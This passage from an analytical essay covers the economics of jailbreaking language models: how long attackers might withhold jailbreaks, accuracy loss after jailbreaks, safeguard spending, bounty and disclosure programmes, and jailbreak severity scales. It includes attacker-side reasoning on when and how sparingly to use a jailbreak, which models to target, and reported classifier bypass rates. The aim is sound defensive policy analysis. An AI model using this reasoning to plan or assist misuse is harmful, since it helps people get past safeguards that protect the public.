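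*U*(*d*) = 2^(−*d*/*h*) × (1 + *d*/*t*)

To find the best delay, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

−(ln 2)/*h* + 1/(*t* + *d*) = 0, so *d* = *h*/ln 2 − *t*

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay sets *t* at 4.3 months, the doubling time that the testing organisation METR gives for the length of task models can complete. With *h* = 6, the best delay is 6/0.693 − 4.3, or about 4.4 months.

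| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value (using it now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.35 |

Waiting is never worthwhile when the half-life is below about three months. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are withholding jailbreaks, so current tests may overestimate how strong safeguards are. The private sharing in 2023 is weak evidence that groups are holding jailbreaks back, since those users wanted to avoid detection and were presumably still using the prompts.

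In the model, an attacker can use the jailbreak only once, which makes waiting look better than it is. Suppose the attacker instead uses it now and, if that doesn't expose it, again after the best delay. If the first use exposes the jailbreak with probability *q*, this plan is worth 1 + (1 − *q*)*U*, compared with *U* for waiting, so waiting is better only if *q* is above 1/*U*. That threshold is 82% with a half-life of six months and 53% with 12 months. A few careful requests are probably much less likely than that to expose the jailbreak, so an attacker with a good one has reason to use it sparingly rather than not at all.

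The result also depends heavily on how value grows with capability. If value doubled each time capability did, an attacker with any half-life above 4.3 months would wait indefinitely. If current models already do everything the attacker needs, as they may for someone writing scam emails, the attacker has no reason to wait. The scammer also wants income now, while a patient group that needs more help than current models can give might gain a lot by waiting.

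A jailbreak's chance of surviving is unlikely to decline smoothly either. The better model that the attacker is waiting for is often newly trained, with new safeguards, so the jailbreak is most likely to fail just when it would become more valuable. If the next model doubles the value of misuse, waiting for it is worthwhile only if the jailbreak has more than an even chance of working on it. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that waiting is much more likely to be worthwhile with a collection of jailbreaks than with a single favourite.

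### The jailbreak tax

The value of each use also depends on the quality of the answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. If *B* is the model's normal accuracy and *J* its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak,

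jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

The tax varied widely among the eight attacks. PAIR, which rewrites the request, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, from 94% to about 8%. If the 76-cent answers in the earlier PAIR example became less accurate by the same proportion, each correct answer would cost about $8.40, and the attacker still wouldn't know which ones were correct. Other attacks imposed almost no tax, and there was no clear link between an attack's success rate and its tax. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) cites similar evidence from an earlier study, in which only two of 38 jailbreaks worked well while keeping the model reasonably capable.

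Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was no lower on larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found the opposite for Anthropic's Claude models. Across 28 jailbreaks and five science benchmarks, mostly in biology, the small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%.

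Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 disguise the text with a cipher, which strong models read easily but weak ones often fail to decode. Several jailbreaks in the earlier study reword or translate the request, and if that damages the question, even a more capable model can't recover it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. Their result is the better guide to current models, which are even stronger than Opus 4.6.

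AISI's automated attack degraded answers even less, reducing Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. It got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts across three protected models. Making the attack better at evading the classifiers didn't make the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise companies not to count on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe to release.

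Attackers have another reason to wait for better models if jailbreaking removes a smaller share of those models' ability. An attacker who moved from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would keep 92% of the model's ability instead of 67%, and Opus 4.6 is also more capable to begin with.

The remaining tax still matters for long projects. In a ten-step process where any error ruins the result, a model that would otherwise make no errors has a 45% chance of getting every step right if it loses 7.7% at each step, and less than a 2% chance if it loses 33.1%. A group building a weapon without expertise may not discover a wrong step until the weapon fails, whereas a fraudster can discard a bad email at a glance.

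The evidence conflicts for tasks in which the model acts by itself over many steps. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, a selection of jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average. On the hacking benchmark CyberGym, OpenAI's best universal jailbreak lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by less than one percentage point. An attacker can also check whether an exploit works by running it, so a jailbreak tax offers the least protection against hacking.

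## How the cost gap affects spending on safeguards

How much a company should spend on safeguards depends on how much harm the next dollar prevents, not on the ratio between an attacker's costs and its own. A $58 jailbreak that produces crude jokes justifies almost no spending, while a $100,000 jailbreak that helps a group build a weapon could justify millions. Economists have studied the same question for ordinary computer security since the early 2000s.

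### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm that protects a single set of information. Their notation gives *v* and *L* different meanings from the ones above. *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, and *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* dollars lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the expected net benefit is

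[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb solved the model for two formulas in which each extra dollar helps less than the one before:

- *S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*
- *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

Here *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. With either formula, the best amount to spend is always below *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss. The proof is short for the formula with *z* in the exponent, which equals *v*e^(−*γz*) with *γ* = −*α* ln *v*. Setting the benefit of the last dollar equal to one dollar gives *z* = ln(*γvL*)/*γ*. Dividing by the expected loss *vL* gives (ln *y*)/*y* with *y* = *γvL*, which never exceeds 1/*e*.

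The best amount to spend is often much lower. For example, suppose *β* is 1 in the formula that includes it, and the first $100,000 of spending halves the risk. If *L* is $400,000 and *v* is 50%, the expected loss without any spending is $200,000, and the firm should spend about $41,000, or 21% of that loss.

The exponential formula can justify spending nothing on a very weak system. With the same *L* and *α*, the firm should spend nothing if *v* is above about 70%, because the money would barely lower the risk. An AI company might face the same situation with harmful information that dozens of websites already publish.

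### Where the 37% limit fails

The limit depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed an example that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and puts the best amount to spend close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition brought it close to 100%. Suppose a firm has an expected loss of $1 million, and every dollar it spends on a defence prevents about $1.11 of that loss until $900,000 has removed all of it. The firm should then spend the whole $900,000, which is 90% of the expected loss.

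Exceptions to the 37% limit may be unusual, since *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended it to many other formulas. Maryland Smith Research (2026) presents the limit as a practical benchmark for company budgets. But it is a weak guide for jailbreaks, because nobody has measured how the chance of a successful attack falls as a company spends more.

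The model also omits fixed costs. A classifier that takes $288,000 of staff time to build, the earlier estimate for Anthropic's June patch, gives no protection until it is finished. If it then removes nearly all of a $500,000 expected loss, it is worth building, at a cost of 58% of that loss.

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophes and the protection of public assets, so the 37% figure shouldn't cap spending on biology safeguards. They also held the chance of an attack fixed. Willemson points out that security spending can make attacks more expensive, an effect their model leaves out. This is a large omission for jailbreaks, because raising the cost of finding one discourages some attackers from trying. The recommended spending can be considerably higher in models where the attacker responds to the defender.

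### Losses that fall on other people

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. One example was disputed cash machine withdrawals, where American banks had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on customers and was almost impossible to meet. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, so liability seems to have made them spend more effectively.

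The economist Hal Varian gave another example. Computer users might pay $100 to protect their own machines but are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon.

The 'victims of a misused language model are often not customers of the company that developed it. For example, someone who loses money to a scam email usually has no account with the company whose model was used to write it. But when safeguards block legitimate requests, they annoy paying customers, who can leave. The company therefore bears most of the cost of blocking too much and only part of the cost of blocking too little.

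Gordon and Loeb's model shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose, again with *β* = 1, that misuse of a language model causes $100 million of expected harm a year and that the first $1 million spent on safeguards would halve it.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Most profitable spending | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.0 million | $10 million |
| 25% | $4.0 million | $20 million |
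| 5% | $1.2 million | $45 million |
| 1% | Nothing | $100 million |

A company that bears 5% of the harm spends $7.8 million less on safeguards than one that bears all of it, and other people lose nearly $35 million more.

Lawsuits, lost trust and government action all make a company bear more of the cost of misuse. The suspension of Fable 5 was a crude way to do this, since Anthropic lost about 18 days of sales over a bypass that it believed had harmed nobody. Legal liability would depend more closely on the actual harm, but victims would often struggle to prove which model the attacker had used. Some companies also spend more on safeguards than a narrow financial calculation would justify. Anthropic accepted many false positives when it launched Fable 5, but FAR.AI's results suggest that the public can't count on every company to do the same.

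### Attackers who switch models

A company's spending on safeguards protects the public less if attackers can switch to another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, get caught or find one that works.

Suppose the best model's help is worth $1,000 to an attacker and a weaker model's help is worth $800. If jailbreaking costs $100 for the best model and $58 for the weaker one, the attacker chooses the best model and gains $900, compared with $742 from the weaker one. Once jailbreaking the best model costs more than $258, the attacker switches to the weaker model and loses only $158 of the original gain. Raising the cost further, even to $14,200, has no more effect on this attacker.

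Open-weight models make switching easier. Davies reports that they are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, so work that takes an expert six hours on a closed model would take about 24 minutes on an open one. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a similar difference in the company's first public contest, in September 2024. Contestants often broke open models from Chinese companies within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. However, the attacker must pay for hardware to run an open-weight model.

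If attackers look for the cheapest adequate model, spending on safeguards helps most when it goes to the weakest models. Making GPT-5.6 Sol twice as hard to break wouldn't change the lowest price in FAR.AI's test, but bringing Grok 4.5 up to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise that price from $58 to $278. But no company has much reason to pay for a rival's safeguards. Anderson compares such problems to overgrazing on a village common, where the solution is "regulatory rather than technical".

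FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists the attacks a flagship model should withstand and relies only on defences that other companies already use. Governments could require it when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models to test most closely. The best safeguards in FAR.AI's test took more than a year of steady investment, but a company that copies published methods should need less. A standard would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so it becomes less useful as those models become more capable.

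The case for concentrating safeguards on the most capable model depends on whether weaker models are adequate for the attacker's task. If only one model can find a subtle flaw in a widely used program, hardening that model protects the public even if every rival is easy to break, because an attacker who needs that flaw can't find it with the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in hacking. If those were jailbreaks of hosted models, the criminals presumably found them more useful than the open-weight alternatives.

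This protection lasts only until a less guarded model catches up, but defenders can use the delay to fix software. Project Glasswing found over 100,000 software flaws between April and July 2026, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*. Once a maker repairs a flaw, attackers can't exploit it when they get a comparable model. A minimum standard for all models would therefore help most against common crime, which many models are capable enough to assist. Stricter safeguards make sense for any model with a dangerous ability that its rivals lack.

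### Where the money goes

AI companies don't publish their safeguard budgets. A team of 50 would cost $15 million a year at $150 an hour, and the largest companies may well have bigger teams. Computing adds to that. It was estimated earlier at $100,000 a day for running classifiers on a very large service and $700,000 for OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks.

Companies also hire outside red-teamers, and Anderson's paper gives a reason to be careful about how they choose them. Under the American Orange Book system, the government evaluated products it intended to use itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, which encouraged vendors to look for the one that would give their product "the easiest ride". An AI company that picks its own testers has the same incentive, so tests by government institutes such as AISI are worth more than their cost suggests.

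Rewards for jailbreaks are small by comparison. Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks offered up to $15,000. The company raised the maximum to $25,000 for a program covering a classifier system for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak in biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

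Gray Swan launched its largest contest so far in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn reports that it covered prompt injection against AI agents, not jailbreaks. Prompt injection often harms the AI company's own customers, which may help explain why companies pay for this research. Even so, $300,000 would pay one person for about a year at $150 an hour.

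More prize money may not produce proportionately more findings. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up a test on an agent takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract new people.

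OpenAI has two other bounty programmes, neither of which normally pays for jailbreaks. The Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), covers problems such as hijacked agents and ways around account bans, and pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn. The Security Bug Bounty covers ordinary software flaws. OpenAI raised its maximum payout from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025 (*Security on the path to AGI*), and to $172,000 including bonuses in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That month OpenAI also announced that it would bring in the security firm Cathedral to look for weaknesses in its systems.

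| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, current | Universal jailbreak in biology | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, since July 2026 | Universal jailbreak in biology | $50,000 |
| Gray Swan contest, October 2026 | Prompt injection against agents | $300,000 in total |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and other abuse | $7,500 |
| OpenAI security bounty, since November 2026 | Software flaws | $172,000 |

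### Bounties and the value of a jailbreak

A bounty has to be high enough to attract researchers, but it needn't match what the jailbreak is worth to anyone. For OpenAI, $50,000 is worth paying if the report lowers the chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage by one in 200,000. A jailbreak's value to an attacker depends on its use. The fraudster in the earlier example would pay at most $730 and the group seeking a weapon up to $100,000, so Anthropic's $35,000 bounty is more than the fraudster would pay but less than the group's maximum.

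Bounties don't measure the cost of discovery well either. Red-teamers needed about 1,736 hours to find one high-risk jailbreak in Anthropic's most efficient classifier system, so a $35,000 reward would have paid them about $20 an hour. A specialist who could find a jailbreak in six hours, as AISI did for GPT-5.5, would earn over $8,000 an hour from OpenAI's bounty. But AISI's jailbreak was for hacking, and one for biology might take longer. Rewards also haven't risen as much as the difficulty of finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's maximum has a little more than doubled since its first programme, far less than the 40-fold difference in effort that AISI reported.

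FAR.AI says its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

The $172,000 for a software flaw is for exceptional findings with every bonus added. An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT earns a base reward of up to $30,000, less than the $50,000 for a jailbreak. OpenAI also has to compete with established outside buyers for software flaws. Comparing the $172,000 with the $50,000 is therefore not a fair way to judge whether OpenAI cares more about flaws that hurt itself, as Anderson's argument would predict.

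### Higher prices, faster patches and vetted users

In the earlier example, the company can remove the fraudster's profit by raising the discovery cost by a factor of 2.6, from $278 to $730, or by cutting the jailbreak's useful life by the same factor. Against a lone attacker, the company should buy whichever improvement is cheaper.

Shortening the time a jailbreak works is more valuable when attackers share it. A hundred fraudsters who copy a jailbreak from a forum avoid the cost of discovering it, however high, but one patch stops them all, even if it doesn't block every attempt. If the patch cut the jailbreak's success rate by 99%, roughly what Anthropic reports for its Fable 5 patch, each successful answer would cost a fraudster about $2.67 instead of 2.7 cents, far more than the 10 cents it brings in.

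To raise the discovery cost, a company has to remove whole kinds of weakness. Anderson illustrates why with a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is 1%. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but finding that many would take 100 million hours.) One remedy Anderson suggests is a single fix that eliminates many bugs at once. For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent is a classifier that recognises harmful content in any wording.

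There is some evidence that spending on safeguards works. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI was until recently pessimistic about defending models against people who want to do as much harm as possible. He is now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse, partly because companies can monitor a model's reasoning and internal activity.

A company can also reserve dangerous abilities for users it has vetted. BriefTea reports that in October 2026 Anthropic merged two earlier schemes into a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Because vetted defenders face fewer false positives, the company can be stricter with everyone else. If checking an organisation costs $1,000, checking 10,000 of them costs $10 million, the same as running the classifiers for 100 days in the earlier example.

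A company that vets users of a restricted version still needs classifiers and patches on the public version if both use the same model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. Someone who jailbreaks the public version may get the same abilities without being vetted. The company could avoid this by training a separate public model without the dangerous knowledge, but for a flagship model that would require another pre-training run, costing $490 million or more.

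## How the cost gap affects the disclosure of jailbreaks

A company can only patch the jailbreaks it knows about, and many of the people who find them work elsewhere. Software companies have the same problem and handle it through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately and keeps it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the company fixes it. Then one of them publishes an advisory, which describes the flaw and tells users what to install. Anthropic (2026) follows this procedure when Claude finds flaws in open-source software, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out.

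A disclosure deadline keeps a company from putting off an expensive repair. If several companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator can warn all of them at once. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988.

### Where the software procedure fits badly

The procedure relies on the finder and the company agreeing that there is a flaw. In software, a demonstration is usually enough to show one. A jailbreak is a flaw only if it gets the model to do something the company meant to block, and it may work on some attempts and fail on others. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether Amazon's researchers had got past a guardrail. Anthropic has since published detailed lists of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block, so people who report jailbreaks can test their results against them. But one boundary on those lists shifts as other models improve,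 because Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. A result that counts as a jailbreak today may count as ordinary use once rival models can find the same flaws.

Coordinated disclosure also relies on a repair ending the danger. Programmers can often remove a faulty line of code for good, but a patch for a jailbreak only lowers its success rate. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Publishing details can still be safe if the prompts that get through are expensive enough to find. In the earlier example, a patch raised the price of an answer to $2.67. Publishing the jailbreak afterwards would lead to little fraud, because that price is too high for a fraudster, but a group seeking a weapon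 would be willing to pay it.

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models. If one company patches its model and publishes the jailbreak, attackers can try it on the others, so every affected company needs a warning before then. Michael Fire and Lior Rokach tried to warn the developers of several leading models about a universal jailbreak. According to Futurism, some companies didn't reply and others answered that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes.

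The gap between the cost of finding a jailbreak and the cost of reusing it makes decisions about disclosure more urgent. A jailbreak that takes about $900 of expert labour to find costs the next person two cents a request, and copying it may take no more skill than pasting text. The high cost of discovery therefore protects the public only while the finder keeps the jailbreak private. Attackers copy software exploits too, but they often have to adapt them to each target.

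### Which companies accept reports

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

| Company and channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Secrecy | Pay |
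|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal, in biology | Non-disclosure agreement that outlasts the repair | Yes |
| Anthropic, public form | Universal, in biology | No terms stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Finder may publish once the timing is agreed | No |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal, in biology | Non-disclosure agreement covering all findings | Yes |
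| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, security programmes | None | Not applicable | No |

Anthropic gives applicants accepted into its biology bounty free access to a model with the current classifiers, along with a set of harmful questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. Participants may disclose that they are taking part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even a resolved one. Anthropic grades reports against an internal rubric at its sole discretion, and it may use or publish submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications.

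Anthropic treats software flaws more openly. In the May 2026 version of its security bounty rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and leaves them free to report similar flaws to other organisations. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue people who follow the rules. But researchers must wait for its written confirmation before publishing, and the rules set no deadline, although Anthropic applies deadlines of 30 and 45 days to flaws in other people's software. The rules also exclude jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to send to a separate email address.

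Researchers outside the bounties can use that address, or the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, to send Anthropic a jailbreak for a biological weapon. This qualifies Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that such researchers have nowhere safe to send one. But the form includes no promise of a reply and no explanation of what the sender may publish afterwards.

The cyber programme, which Anthropic set up after the suspension of Fable 5, is much closer to normal practice in software. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its difference from the biology bounty to government pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. Pressure probably explains when Anthropic set up the programme, but the difference in terms may also reflect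 the subject. Defenders can use a published cyber technique to test their own systems, whereas almost nobody outside the AI companies needs a working biology jailbreak.

Google objects to taking jailbreaks through a disclosure programme, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks users to report bad answers through the product instead. A bounty suits a flaw with a definite repair, and a single weakness could produce thousands of reports that differ only in wording. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and excludes only those that produce forbidden content.

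Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The rapid-response experiment by Peng and colleagues supports this, although its patches worked less well on altered attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting channels, a thumbs-down button with no acknowledgement and a legal form with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had room to describe a jailbreak method. Even if Google is right that a single report seldom leads to a quick repair, its staff need to know how a universal jailbreak works, and they can't learn that from a complaint about one answer.

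SpaceXAI takes reports about its models by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed it a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave, who has contacts at most of the large developers, describes a better but uneven experience, in which companies listen but dispute how severe the problem is and set their own timetable.

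### The argument over secrecy

The case for secrecy is that people can easily copy a jailbreak and a company can only partly repair it. A participant in Anthropic's biology bounty also learns the test questions and details of the classifiers, which would help an attacker even after Anthropic had patched the participant's jailbreak. AISI could see the policy wording and classifier verdicts when it attacked GPT-5.6 Sol, and its fast results suggest how useful such details can be.

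Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They want agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies at any time. Under the current terms, a researcher who joins one company's bounty can't be sure they may warn a second company about the same jailbreak. That restriction is hard to defend on safety grounds, because it leaves the second company's users exposed while protecting the first company's reputation.

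Secrecy also removes one of the rewards for reporting. The hobbyist in the earlier example valued a jailbreak at $300 in enjoyment and reputation, and a permanent ban on talking about it takes away the reputation. Some hobbyists will then post the jailbreak on social media instead. An open programme can reward people partly with public credit, which costs the company nothing. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News mostly criticised the non-disclosure agreement, and one wrote that signing it was "a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many skilled people stayed away.

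Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from freer contract terms. Anthropic publishes its terms, so this interest doesn't make their account of the contracts less accurate, but their view that companies understate severity comes from one side of a dispute.

### Liability for what a company knows

A report creates a record that the company knew about a danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a warning from legal scholars that such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A company may therefore prefer not to receive the report, or at least not to acknowledge it. Although liability would give a company a reason to spend more on safeguards, it can also discourage the company from learning where they fail.

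The evidence that this happens is indirect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and later retreated from that position. This suggests that OpenAI worried about liability, but not that it ignored any report. A shortage of staff to read reports would explain SpaceXAI's silence equally well. Companies also create similar records voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it published AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

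Ignoring a report is also risky, because the sender keeps a copy. A court may be harsher on a company that did nothing than on one that tried to fix the problem. If a neutral organisation received reports and logged the date it forwarded each one, a company would gain even less from ignoring them.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Companies can't agree on how quickly to repair a jailbreak, or on what a report is worth, unless they agree on how serious it is. The draft scale that Anthropic is developing with other companies gives each jailbreak a score on four axes:

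| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do as much | Greatly speeds up experts at something dangerous |
| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

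The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has produced one very dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others. The rule prevents a company from playing down a report by lowering the level afterwards, but the company can still play it down in the original scoring, which requires considerable judgement.

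Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in common logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Using a jailbreak to find the same flaw today adds no capability because every scanner detects it, so the level falls to CJS-0.

It makes sense to measure a jailbreak's severity against current tools, since the harm comes from the extra help it gives. By Anthropic's account, the bypass that Amazon reported would add almost no capability. But if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, every comparable model's jailbreaks are then rated less severe, and its maker has less reason to fix them.

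The discoverability axis creates another problem. A jailbreak scores lower while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a company can reduce its severity score by getting the finder to sign a confidentiality agreement. The lower score is a reasonable measure of the current danger, but using it to decide what to repair first could delay fixes for confidential jailbreaks and give someone else time to rediscover them.

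Resilient Cyber bases its criticisms on experience with CVSS, the system that has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave companies a shared way to describe how severe flaws are, but many used it alone to decide what to repair, and research cited in the article found that this worked no better than choosing at random. A later system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It allowed organisations to cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. An equivalent for jailbreaks would require records of which jailbreaks attackers use, and AI companies hold most of those records.

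The writer also objects that the scale ignores where a model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent that can change a firm's live systems than on a customer-service chatbot. The writer also questions whether companies should own the scale that rates their products, and would prefer a neutral body. The article names a scoring project at OWASP, a software security organisation, as the most natural home. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project, but the objection to companies rating their own products holds regardless of who takes over the scale.

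### 0DIN's formula

Mozilla's 0DIN programme buys jailbreaks and ranks them with a formula, which it sets out in *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. With the symbols simplified,

score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*Q*)

*V* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, *M* is the share of tested models it works on, *R* is the share of subjects it works on, and *Q* is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three companies out of five, seven models out of ten and two subjects out of three, and the average answer quality is 0.8. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

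Unlike Anthropic's scale, the formula includes the number of companies a jailbreak affects, which matters for deciding whom to warn. It leaves out what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. A jailbreak that works on only the most capable of the ten models, but gives perfect answers on every subject, would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 6.65. That is lower than the score of 0DIN's example, although this jailbreak may well be more dangerous.

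The choice of topics also affects the result. 0DIN's standard tests cover two illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel, so getting a model to recite copyrighted text raises *R* as much as getting help with anthrax. Software grades the answers by looking for expected content, which makes scores repeatable but can't show that instructions would work. 0DIN also rejects jailbreaks that work only on Grok, Mistral or Cohere's Command R models, which it considers too easy to break. That is sensible for a buyer of new techniques, but an attacker looking for the cheapest adequate model has no reason to exclude these models.

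### What a finder should publish

Publishing everything at once puts the most pressure on the company, gives the finder full credit and lets customers avoid a weak product. It also spares every attacker the work of finding the jailbreak, before the company has a patch. Withholding everything avoids that, but if the finder doesn't tell the company either, the jailbreak keeps working for anyone who rediscovers it. In July 2026 the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a decision to withhold. Outsiders can't test a jailbreak they haven't seen, so the announcement is an unverified claim. Resilient Cyber likewise calls Pliny's reported jailbreak of Fable 5 "alleged".

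FAR.AI published a redacted report that gives success counts, costs and general kinds of technique but leaves out operational details. Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted version before publication, and they now offer it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers.

FAR.AI's figures suggest that the redaction makes an attack roughly 15 times more expensive. Random search on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $5,000 for at least 40,000 runs, or at most 12.5 cents a run. Nearly half of the red-teamer's candidates worked, so an attacker with the unredacted list would need to test about two. Testing two on all 72 requests in one field would cost $18, compared with $278 for random search. The higher cost may deter a casual user, but the fraudster in the earlier example would still make a profit at $278.

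Redaction also makes deadlines safer. Suppose a deadline shortens the repair by *s* days, and the jailbreak does harm worth *k* a day while it is secret and *K* a day once it is public. If the company misses the deadline with probability *q*, by *d* days, the deadline reduces total harm roughly when

*ks* > *qKd*

If a fraudster using a jailbreak costs victims $500 a day, a deadline that cuts the repair time from 180 days to 60 prevents $60,000 of fraud. But suppose the company misses the deadline by ten days and the finder publishes the full prompts on the original date. If 100 fraudsters copy them, victims lose $500,000 before the repair, so the deadline is worthwhile only if the chance of missing it is below 12%. If the finder instead publishes a general description, and only five fraudsters manage to rebuild the jailbreak from it, victims lose $25,000. The deadline is then worthwhile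 even if the company is certain to miss it by ten days.

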